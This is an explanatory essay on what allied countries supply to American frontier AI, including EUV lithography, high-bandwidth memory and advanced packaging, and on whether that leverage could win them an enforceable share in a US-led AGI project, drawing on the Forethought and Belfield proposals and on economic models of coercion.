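# What allies supply to American frontier AI, and whether it could buy them an enforceable share

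## The supply chain of an American AGI project and the idea of an allied share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work. An AGI project here means a US-led effort to build it, run by either a government or a private company. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already train frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, which takes the world's largest stocks of advanced chips. American firms design most of those chips, but companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea do much of the work of turning the designs into working machines. The governments of those countries therefore have some control over things an American project needs. It is an open question in AI governance whether they could trade that control for a lasting say in the project or will only ever receive money.

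### From silicon wafer to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running large models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs one called Blackwell. American companies held about 69% of the world chip design market in 2024, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government survey of the industry. They also lead in the specialised software that engineers use to lay out circuits. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics (a US-based subsidiary of Germany's Siemens) control about 70% of sales.

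A chip begins as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco lead the wafer market. The chipmaker lays a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist and projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Etching strips away the unprotected film, and ion implantation adds the impurities that form transistors. Four Japanese companies sell roughly three quarters of the world's high-end photoresist. They have a near-monopoly on photoresist for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which is used to print the most advanced chips.

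Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. American firms lead in most other types of chipmaking machine, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in deposition, etching and process control. In the third quarter of 2025, US firms earned 43.7% of the revenue of the ten largest equipment makers, compared with 27.7% for Dutch firms and 24.1% for Japanese ones.

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, fabricates the chips. It took 72.3% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung of South Korea came second with 6.5%. Those figures include old and cheap chips as well as new ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements. It now does some of this work in the United States, where its plant near Phoenix, Arizona, produces Blackwell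 wafers in volume.

Those wafers then leave the country for advanced packaging, which joins two large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common silicon base to make a Blackwell accelerator. All of TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging Blackwell needs is in Taiwan, about 7,000 miles from Phoenix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, placed beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. The stacks come from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea, or from the Taiwanese and Japanese plants of the American company Micron. Memory and packaging matter as much to the finished product as the processor die does, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The American plants that should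 supply the missing packaging and HBM will start production in 2028 at the earliest.

The packaged accelerator crosses the Pacific again for assembly into servers. Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, now builds Blackwell boards in Texas, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*. Assembly is the most visible part of the return to American soil but perhaps not the most important, since chips account for more than 95% of the value of what goes into a leading AI server rack, according to an industry report covered by the trade publication I-Connect007.

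The last step in the supply chain is electricity, which no foreign supplier dominates. The obstacle is the American grid. A new power plant typically waits about five years for a connection, up from under two years in 2008, as Akimitsu reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Allies with spare power and land could offer a way around this wait.

Akimitsu, an economist, also scores the layers of this chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A sole supplier scores 100², or 10,000. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

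| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

In this table, the United States is strongest mostly in the less concentrated layers, and its allies are strongest in the most concentrated ones. This is the basic case for thinking allies have leverage, but it needs two qualifications. First, a chokepoint is a step that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot quickly replace or work around, and the index measures only how concentrated the suppliers are. Second, the United States and its allies do not control every chokepoint. China produces about 99% of the world's primary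 gallium, a metal used in chips, and no bargain among allies would change that.

### A purchase and an enforceable share

Allied companies currently sell their inputs, so they get paid but have no say over what anyone builds with them. For example, Nvidia noticed early that advanced packaging, scarce since 2023, was in short supply, and it booked large volumes of TSMC's wafer and packaging capacity, along with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and other parts, before its competitors did.

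Suppose a Korean company sells the memory for a large American data centre. Once the buyer has paid, South Korea has no claim on the models trained there. Now suppose the Korean government had made its approval of the sale conditional on receiving a twentieth of the data centre's computing time. If the machines are all in Texas, Korea is relying on a promise. A later US administration could cut off the access, and Korea would be left with only the company's payment for the memory. Cutting off access would be much harder if Korea's twentieth ran in a building outside Seoul, with Korean staff and electricity.

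An enforceable share is a lasting right to votes, access, equity or hosted computing that the supplier can defend if the United States tries to withdraw it. Computing located in South Korea comes close to this. Most of the difficulty is in defending the right, because a treaty can easily grant a seat on a board, but the seat is worth little if the largest member can ignore the board without consequences.

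### Forethought's proposal

In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a detailed attempt to write allied shares into an AGI project. The author describes the note as work in progress, does not currently plan to pursue this line of research, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global network of communications satellites.

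The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them, which in the author's view gives them "hard power" over AI development. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it approved, and could contribute goods or services instead of money. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the technical work.

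Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, despite its place in the supply chain, to improve the chance that China will join as an ordinary member. Taiwan could still apply under the name "Chinese Taipei", and the author suggests in a footnote that it might get equity at a reduced rate in return for providing chip plants.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, broadly those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. Countries that join later could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include the choice of AI company, the constraints on the values the AI is trained to have, the deployment of a model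 and any amendment of the treaty. They need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The allies' protection here comes almost entirely from the rule that six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, which lets any four block one. Their equity gives them little influence, since eight countries sharing 15% have less than 2% each on average. Companies may buy equity but may not vote, so the American share of the vote could exceed its 52% share of equity. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone, unless the treaty fixed the American vote separately. The allies would therefore have a collective veto on major decisions but very little power to initiate anything.

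Forethought begins with inducements that might lead Washington to accept even that. Allies would share the cost. Foreign researchers, who might hesitate to help make the United States wholly dominant, would be more willing to take part, and so might some of the best American researchers. The project could get priority access to chips and persuade ASML and TSMC to expand. An international structure would also add checks against any one actor gaining too much power.

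The supply-chain countries could also threaten to stop selling the United States accelerators, EUV machines or other essential equipment, or to supply China instead. Allies could threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or start a rival programme modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. The most extreme threats are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

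The author concedes that many of these demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but gives two replies. The first is that governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all their power if excluded. The second is that the project requires so little of the United States that the threats need not be very credible. The second reply is reasonable up to a point, but a share that requires so little of the United States also does little to constrain it.

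Taiwan's absence from the founders weakens the threat to withhold accelerators. Nvidia designs them in the United States, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. The founders could hold back lithography machines, memory and Japanese materials, which matter a great deal, but the chip plants and packaging lines belong to a company whose home government would have no founder's vote. If the aim is to turn supply-chain power into rights, leaving out Taiwan gives up one of the strongest sources of that power for the sake of Chinese membership that may never happen.

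The author mainly doubts whether such a project is a good idea at all. It could be slow and bureaucratic, make bad decisions, and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The author also calls the membership unjust to most of the world's population. In a footnote, the author reports growing more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The project is more likely to come about if American leaders expect AI to improve itself explosively fast, but the author thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet.

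### A partnership that Washington would run

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a different bargain, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. Under his proposal, governments and companies would jointly order the next generation of AI chips, build a pilot cluster, train a frontier model on it and expand if the pilot went well. The members this time include Taiwan, along with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and European allies. Belfield sees the closest precedent as the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay in and the United States leads.

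Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding, but expects none of these to be adopted because each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield thinks the US government would more likely decide after notifying or consulting the other countries, and that the clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Forethought would put half the computing abroad and add technical safeguards such as shared kill switches and model weights split among the founders.

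Under Belfield's proposal, allies would have access to the trained model, either through a central service or through licensed bodies in their own countries, and could leave if they disliked where the project was going. The right to leave gives a government the most leverage before it delivers its machines, when leaving would do real damage to the project. Leaving afterwards might do hardly any. The arrangement is therefore closer to a purchase that relies on goodwill than to an enforceable share.

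Belfield argues that allies would have leverage because they could start their own project if Washington insisted on going alone. They could pool Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia, which would at least slow the American project. But he acknowledges that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could take over that role. American negotiators would also know that the allies would much prefer to join an American project.

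### What exists now

No allied AGI project exists on either model. Belfield noted in 2024 that states had held no significant dialogue on the details of one. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative deals with allied supply chains but is not a joint project to build AGI. Private American laboratories develop frontier AI on chips and computing that they and their cloud partners buy on the market, and the suppliers' governments get no votes in return.

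Cost-sharing is also a weaker reason for partnership than it was in 2024, when Belfield listed it first among his reasons for bringing in allies. He could then describe a computing cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars as a bet that would stake a whole company. *Taiwan at the Core* reports that Amazon alone expects to spend more than $230 billion on capital investment in 2026, and the nine largest American and Chinese cloud companies about $830 billion together. Those sums cover many data centres, so they are only loosely comparable to the cost of a single cluster. Forethought's author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and at that price even these companies might welcome help. For now, the American companies have little need for an ally's money, but no buyer can quickly get more EUV machines, advanced packaging or HBM at any price.

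## How to judge what an input is worth in a bargain

Suppose an allied government threatened to stop supplying a scarce input unless it received a share in the AGI project. American negotiators would have to estimate what would happen if deliveries stopped. Five tests cover most of what they would need to know.

| Test | Question | Answer that helps the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | How long would the buyer need to restore the supply from other sources, at the same quality and volume? | Many years |
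| Delay | How soon after the cut would the project run short? | Weeks or months |
| Relative loss | Which side would lose more, counting retaliation? | The buyer |
| Control | Who can stop the deliveries? | The supplier's government, and not only a company |
| Continuing need | Must the input keep arriving after the deal? | Yes |

An input can do very well on one test and fail another. For example, a company can charge a high price for a machine that would take ten years to copy, but the company's government has little leverage over a buyer that already owns enough of those machines.

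### The gap between having an input and losing it

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) offers a formal measure of this kind of power. In its model, a dominant country, the hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from inputs it controls unless they pay, change what they buy or make a political concession. A firm gives in only if it would lose less by doing so than by going without the inputs, so the hegemon's power is the gap between what the firm could earn with the inputs and what it could earn without them.

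The hegemon can widen the gap by making its own input more attractive or the alternatives worse. Clayton and colleagues point out that cheap exports do both, because they discourage other countries from building up their own producers. An ally that wants leverage over the United States therefore has a reason to keep its input cheap and plentiful. High prices would bring in more money now but encourage American buyers to look for a substitute.

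To see how the gap depends on market share, take a buyer that gets an input from several foreign suppliers. Let w be the share of its spending that goes to the suppliers who withdraw. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the buyer can swap one supplier's version for another's. If one version becomes 1% more expensive relative to the rest, the buyer's relative purchases of it fall by about s%. When the suppliers withdraw, the buyer's price index for the input rises by a factor of

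(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

The price index is the cost of a given amount of useful input, taking into account that the remaining versions are imperfect substitutes. Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods and at 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The table below uses 6 and 1.78 rounded to 2.

| Share withdrawn (w) | Price index at s = 6 | Price index at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
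| 85% | 1.5 times | 6.7 times |
| 95% | 1.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times | 100 times |

The last few percentage points of a share of supply are worth the most. At s = 2, going from 85% to 95% triples the price increase, and going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Even a small alternative supplier is therefore very valuable to the buyer. Ease of substitution matters at least as much as share, because losing 99% of an easily replaced input causes a 2.5-fold price increase, while losing 85% of one that is hard to replace causes a 6.7-fold increase.

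Domestic production weakens the threat further. Suppose the buyer already spends half its budget for the input at home, and the withdrawing suppliers hold 95% of the foreign half. Clayton and colleagues assume that the elasticity between home and foreign versions is half the elasticity among foreign ones. The overall price index then rises to 1.24 times its original level instead of 1.8 times in the s = 6 case, and to about 4.5 times instead of 20 in the s = 2 case. American chip plants could therefore weaken the allies' threat long before they made the country self-sufficient.

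All this can only illustrate the American case. Clayton and colleagues treat the buyer as small, so that its search for other suppliers does not move world prices. A small country that lost its Korean memory chips could perhaps buy from Micron at about the going rate, but the American data centre companies buy so much that Micron would run out of capacity. Clayton and colleagues also assume a medium run, in which firms have time to rearrange their purchases completely but not to build new industries. They leave "time to build" to future research. A real cut would probably hurt more than this at first and less after new plants had opened.

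The model also allows only the hegemon to make threats, but here the hegemon is the buyer, and the question is what power its suppliers have over it. Clayton and colleagues estimate the power of an "American Coalition" by counting exports from the euro area, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea among the inputs that Washington could deny to third countries. Dutch lithography machines add to American power if the Dutch follow Washington's lead, and they give the Netherlands power over the United States only if the Dutch are prepared to withhold them.

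### What market share leaves out

Dividing 10,000 by each of Akimitsu's concentration scores gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. The result is one for EUV lithography (a score of about 10,000), about 1.2 for advanced packaging (8,100) and 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory (4,174). There are several reasons not to treat these numbers as a ranking of leverage.

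One problem with the scores is that they count companies, while a bargain between states depends on countries. Akimitsu gives developers of frontier models a score of around 490 when each company counts separately, and about 5,500 when the companies are grouped by country. The problem is milder for memory. SK hynix and Samsung compete with each other, but both are under the jurisdiction of the South Korean government, which could control a larger share of the market than either company does.

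An input can also have a high score and still be easy to replace. Gallium, a near-monopoly of China's, scores 9,804, almost as much as EUV lithography. But gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that the world's existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times current gallium production if refiners installed the equipment to recover it. No company other than ASML could make EUV machines by adding equipment to an existing production line, so gallium would very probably be much faster to replace.

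The price of an input also doesn't show how much damage its loss would do. Akimitsu uses the standard result that when an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the finished product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If a chemical makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip cost about 1% more, and the chipmaker would pay. But if the chemical stopped arriving, the chipmaker could make no chips. So for cheap inputs, a threat to cut off supply matters much more than a threat to raise the price.

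This exposes a weakness in using the power formula for chips. The main estimates by Clayton and colleagues divide the economy into two sectors, finance and everything else, and weight the loss in each by its share of spending. Treating the chemical the same way would imply that a hundredfold rise in its effective price adds less than 5% to the cost of the chip. That approximation is reasonable for broad sectors, where firms can use a little less of one thing and a little more of another, but it is badly wrong for a chemical that the process cannot do without.

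Chipmaking has many inputs of this sort. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A substitute has to meet extreme purity standards and then go through qualification, in which a chipmaker tests a new supplier's product before using it in production. According to the same article, a supplier's power depends, besides market share, on switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity. The last three determine how long a buyer could manage without the supplier and how long replacing it would take.

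### How long a cut takes to hurt

Suppose a buyer plans to grow its stock of AI chips g-fold a year. After T years, the planned stock is g^T times today's. If deliveries stop completely now and no chips wear out, the buyer will still have today's stock, which is 1/g^T of what it planned.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the total stock grew threefold in 2025 and projected similar growth in 2026. At 2.5-fold growth, a one-year halt in additions leaves the buyer with 40% of the computing capacity it had planned, and a two-year halt leaves 16%. At threefold growth, the figures are 33% and 11%.

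That is what happens if finished chips stop arriving. If the cut is further up the supply chain, and a chipmaker receives no more lithography machines, it can still use the ones it has. It keeps making chips at the present rate and loses only the expected growth in output. The buyer's stock of chips then rises by a fixed amount each year, and after T years it is (1 + T × ln g)/g^T of the planned stock, where ln g is the natural logarithm of g (about 0.92 when g is 2.5).

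| Length of cut | Finished chips stop | Chip output stays at its present rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% of planned stock | 92% |
| 1 year | 40% | 77% |
| 2 years | 16% | 45% |
| 3 years | 6% | 24% |

These figures use g = 2.5. After six months, the project has lost more than a third of its planned computing if chips are halted, but only 8% if machines are halted, which it might hardly notice. Even the right-hand column probably overstates how quickly an upstream cut would take effect. Chipmakers would still be installing machines that had arrived earlier, they could switch production lines from phone processors to AI chips, and designers would keep getting more computing out of each wafer. Every stage between the missing input and the data centre also holds some inventory, most of which would have to be used up before the project ran short.

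There is a buffer even for finished chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not know exactly how many were running, but the figure was about 16 million if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six. If all sales had stopped then, installing the chips already sold would have increased the working stock by between a quarter and two thirds.

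As another buffer, a determined government could take over computing that other people are using. According to the same article, Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other uses. If an AGI project somehow went from a fifth of the world's computing to four fifths, it would have four times as much without a single new chip. OpenAI's computing has been growing about fourfold a year, so this would put the project roughly one year ahead of schedule. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some of those chips are outside American reach and the displaced customers would be furious. The buffer also shrinks as the leading laboratories grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% and quadruple their computing each year, while the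 world total triples, use about 80% within five years.

Rapid AI progress complicates both sides' plans. A cut in supply does damage only from when the project runs short until the buyer replaces the input or stops needing it. If a cut takes two years to cause a shortage and the buyer needs six years to replace the input, the supplier can inflict four years of damage. If the project would reach AGI in three years anyway, the damage lasts only one year. If it would reach AGI in eighteen months, the cut does no damage.

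An American effort to rebuild a lost industry would also have to catch up with an expected chip supply that grows 2.5-fold every year. If a new plant took three years to build and then restored the volume of chips the buyer was receiving on the day of the cut, it would supply about 6% of what the buyer had expected to receive by then.

If AGI is close, the suppliers with the most leverage are those near the end of the chain, who provide finished chips, packaging and memory. Threats from makers of machines and raw materials would matter only in a longer race. If AGI is fifteen years away, these earlier suppliers may have more leverage, because the United States would have time to build packaging lines and memory plants but might still be struggling to copy an EUV machine. Slower growth in computing would also weaken every threat to withhold it. If computing grew 1.5-fold a year, a one-year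 halt would leave the buyer with 67% of the computing it had planned. Epoch AI doubts that the present pace can last without dramatic economic change, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Who would lose more

A supplier that stops selling also loses its customer. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) defines economic power as a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by withdrawing from trade. Using a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries, it calculates what each country in all 3,160 possible pairs would lose in the short run, before prices could adjust, if the two stopped trading with each other. In the median pair, one country's loss was more than four times the other's. The losses were close to equal in only about one pair in seven.

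The United States was the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships. Canada would lose about a tenth of its economic activity in a complete break, and the United States about 1% or less. Larger economies tend to be the stronger side, almost entirely because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of their activity. Bhattathiripad and Veetil conclude that the balance between two countries depends on how much of each one's production relies on trade it cannot replace.

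This is discouraging for an ally considering a confrontation, but the calculation covers all trade between two countries at once, and 50 industries are far too few to single out EUV machines or stacked memory. National output may also be the wrong measure, because an American government that believed it was in a race with China might care much more about a year's delay in AI than about losing 1% of output. An ally could plausibly win a contest confined to one critical input and then lose the general trade war that followed, so the United States would have a strong reason to widen the dispute.

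Dylan develops this into three conditions for leverage in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, drew them from interviews with former American and Dutch officials about export controls on ASML's machines. A middle power must control an asset that the leading powers cannot easily replace. Losing access must hurt the leading power more than it hurts the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand escalation, at least for a relevant period, whether in the same supply chain or in other areas such as finance and security. By Dylan's account, ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could hope for, yet it gave the Dutch little leverage over Washington.

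The second condition looks too strict if taken literally. Suppose South Korea asks for a twentieth of a data centre's computing time and threatens to stop its memory exports if refused. A halt might well hurt South Korea more than the United States. Washington could still agree, because it would compare its own losses from a halt with what it would give up by agreeing. Which side would lose more matters mainly because it affects whether Washington believes the threat, and a small demand does not make a threat that would be ruinous to carry out more believable.

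Endurance is probably the hardest condition to meet. The United States can use its foreign direct product rule to extend export controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology or software. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that Washington might also respond to even a fairly mild attempt by allies to build independent capacity with licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and the trade powers it already uses for semiconductors. Allied users have also seen how quickly they can lose access. In June 2026 a US export control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

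These measures work fast, and the "relevant period" in Dylan's third condition has to be long enough for the ally's own threat to take effect. If withholding machines takes two years to hurt the American project, while losing access to American processors, cloud services or intelligence hurts the ally within weeks, the ally must endure that harm for most of two years before the American project suffers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to do so while relying on American protection against China. Brookings concludes that allies should not use their supply positions to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides, which may well keep trade flowing but would not on its own get an ally a vote.

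### Who can stop the deliveries

A company's market share can be a poor measure of its country's leverage, though newspapers often equate the two. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country's companies supply and which are located on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one is located there. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor an element's location establishes government control.

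Micron, for example, makes memory in Japan and Taiwan. The Japanese government could in principle refuse an export licence for the memory made in Japan, but Micron is an American company, so the US government can press it directly. TSMC's Arizona plant is the opposite case. Taiwan's government has authority over the parent company but cannot stop a wafer from leaving Arizona. For now, it could stop the wafer later, because it has to go to Taiwan for packaging.

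Companies have power because they can choose which customers to serve first and set licence terms and technical standards, but they mostly use it to earn money. A memory maker with scarce capacity will seek high prices, long contracts and prepayment. Its shareholders would not expect it to ask for a say in how American laboratories train their models. If only the company can withhold the input, it will probably sell it on good terms.

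A government that wants something other than money needs the legal power to make deliveries conditional, and it must be willing to use that power against one of its most valuable companies. The company would lobby hard against this and might ask for compensation or threaten to move production abroad.

American jurisdiction further limits what such a government can do. The foreign direct product rule can stop a foreign company from selling to other buyers, though it cannot force the company to supply an American one. If an ally refuses to supply the American project, Washington may also block sales to the ally's next best customer. The ally would then have unsold machines and a much worse outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal.

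### What the supplier can still withhold

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party makes a commitment it cannot take back and the other then reopens the terms. Clayton and colleagues apply the idea to countries that rely on a hegemon's inputs and let their own alternatives decline, so that they have no other source when the hegemon later raises its demands. An ally that supplied an AGI project in return for promised rights would face the same problem, because its bargaining position is strongest just before it delivers and weakens as the buyer gets what it needs.

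Suppose, for illustration, that an ally's machines are worth 100 to the project, and the ally wants access to the resulting AI, worth 30, as well as the purchase price. Before delivery, the United States would lose 100 if the ally refused, so giving up 30 is sensible. After delivery, the ally can withhold only spare parts and maintenance, worth perhaps 10. The United States would then save 30 and lose 10 by breaking its promise. The ally could defend access worth about 10, and anything more would depend on American goodwill or Washington's concern for its reputation. That concern may be real, since a hegemon can gain by limiting its own coercion in Clayton and colleagues' model.

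AGI would make the problem worse. In an essay on how middle powers could avoid being left behind, Forethought raises the possibility that the United States honours a bargain of chips for access until it has superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and then changes its mind. By then it might no longer need its allies' support. Forethought argues that the longer middle powers wait to press for binding commitments, the less leverage they will have. If AI helped American companies learn to make an input themselves, the United States might need to import it for only a few more years, rather than for decades.

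Until then, how quickly a supplier loses its hold depends on the input. A data centre uses electricity the moment it arrives, so a supplier of power can withhold it on any day of the contract. Chips last for years after delivery, but a chipmaker keeps its hold while the buyer's stock is growing. At 2.5-fold growth a year, today's whole stock is only 16% of what the buyer plans to have in two years, and the other 84% can still be withheld. If growth stopped, the chipmaker's hold would shrink to repairs and replacements. Knowledge is the hardest input to withhold once it has been shared. If a Canadian researcher explains a training method to American colleagues and then goes home, the colleagues still know the method.

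## Dutch lithography machines

ASML, a Dutch company, is the usual example of an ally's power over AI. Nobody else makes EUV machines, and TSMC could not make Nvidia's processors without them. If any input could earn an ally more than its price, it should be this one. The Dutch and American governments have argued for years over where ASML may sell, and their dispute provides some evidence of how much bargaining power the company gives the Dutch government.

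### How the machines print a chip

A lithography machine directs light onto a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and focuses the patterned light on a coated wafer. The smallest feature it can print in a single exposure is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the chipmaker's process. The table uses a k of 0.3, which is close to the practical limit.

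| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard (low-NA) EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Immersion machines, the most advanced type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, already put water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture. To print much finer features, the industry needed a shorter wavelength. Chipmakers can get below 43 nanometres with DUV by exposing the same layer several times with offset patterns, but every extra exposure takes time and ruins some chips. By Dylan's account, immersion machines can make the chip generations from 40 down to 7 nanometres, and EUV takes over at 5. (These names are now only labels, and no part of a "5-nanometre" chip need measure five nanometres.)

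In an EUV machine, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second heats it to about 220,000°C, turning it into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has a stack of coatings, each a few nanometres thick, but still loses about 30% of the light. After ten reflections only 0.7^10, or about 3%, is left, so the source has to be powerful.

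The mask is also a mirror, with the pattern drawn in a material that absorbs EUV. Other mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer while the mask and wafer move in sync. A recent standard machine processes 220 to 230 wafers an hour, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*.

### Why ASML is the only maker

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and ASM International, and government subsidies paid for about half of its research in its early years. Meanwhile, the US Department of Energy was funding EUV research. Congress cut that funding in 1996, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss, a German optics company, started their own EUV consortium in 1998, and the two groups merged a year later. Trade tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon,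 the main Japanese lithography companies.

ASML received a licence to make EUV machines. Two years after the merger, it completed the purchase of Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. Dylan writes that this left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents. Decisions by the US government and Intel therefore contributed considerably to ASML's monopoly.

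Today the main barrier is engineering difficulty. Estimates put the cost of developing EUV in the tens of billions of dollars. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025 and has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A single EUV light source has more than 450,000 components. ASML also stations engineers beside its customers' machines, and they can learn some of the work, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, only by doing it.

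### Output, orders and prices

In July, ASML (2026) expected to be able to make about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines this year. It plans to raise both figures by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring EUV output to about 85 machines and then 110. In October the company said even this would not meet demand. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that some customers have already expressed interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030.

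At the end of 2025, ASML had €25.5 billion of unfilled EUV orders, more than twice its EUV sales for that year. By July 2026, orders nearly filled its planned 2027 output of standard EUV machines, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's call with analysts.

ASML does not publish a price list, but its sales give a rough average. EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company expects that to grow by more than 45% in 2026, to about €17 billion. Divided among 65 machines, this is about €260 million each. A standard machine probably costs somewhat less, because the total includes a few of the more expensive high-NA models.

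€17 billion is about $20 billion, or less than 3% of what the nine largest American and Chinese cloud companies expect to spend on capital investment in 2026. ASML could charge more. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, agreed on the July call that the current market gives it more flexibility on pricing.

### What comes from America and Germany

ASML assembles EUV machines in the Netherlands, but several of their essential parts come from other countries.

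| Part or right | Supplier | Country |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego | United States |
| Licence for EUV technology | Department of Energy | United States |
| Electron-beam tools that find defects | HMI, an ASML subsidiary in San Jose | United States |
| Chips inside the machine, and the software used to design them | Various | Mostly United States |
| Laser that strikes the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
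| Mirrors | Zeiss | Germany |

ASML's largest research site outside Europe is also American, at the former Silicon Valley Group campus in Wilton, Connecticut.

Cymer's San Diego factory seems to give the United States much more power over ASML than the Department of Energy licence that is often cited. American patents usually last 20 years, so those from the 1990s have probably expired. If the Netherlands stopped sending machines to American customers, Washington could stop Cymer from exporting light sources, and ASML would soon be unable to finish an EUV machine for anyone. Owning Cymer would not help ASML much, because American export law applies to a factory in California.

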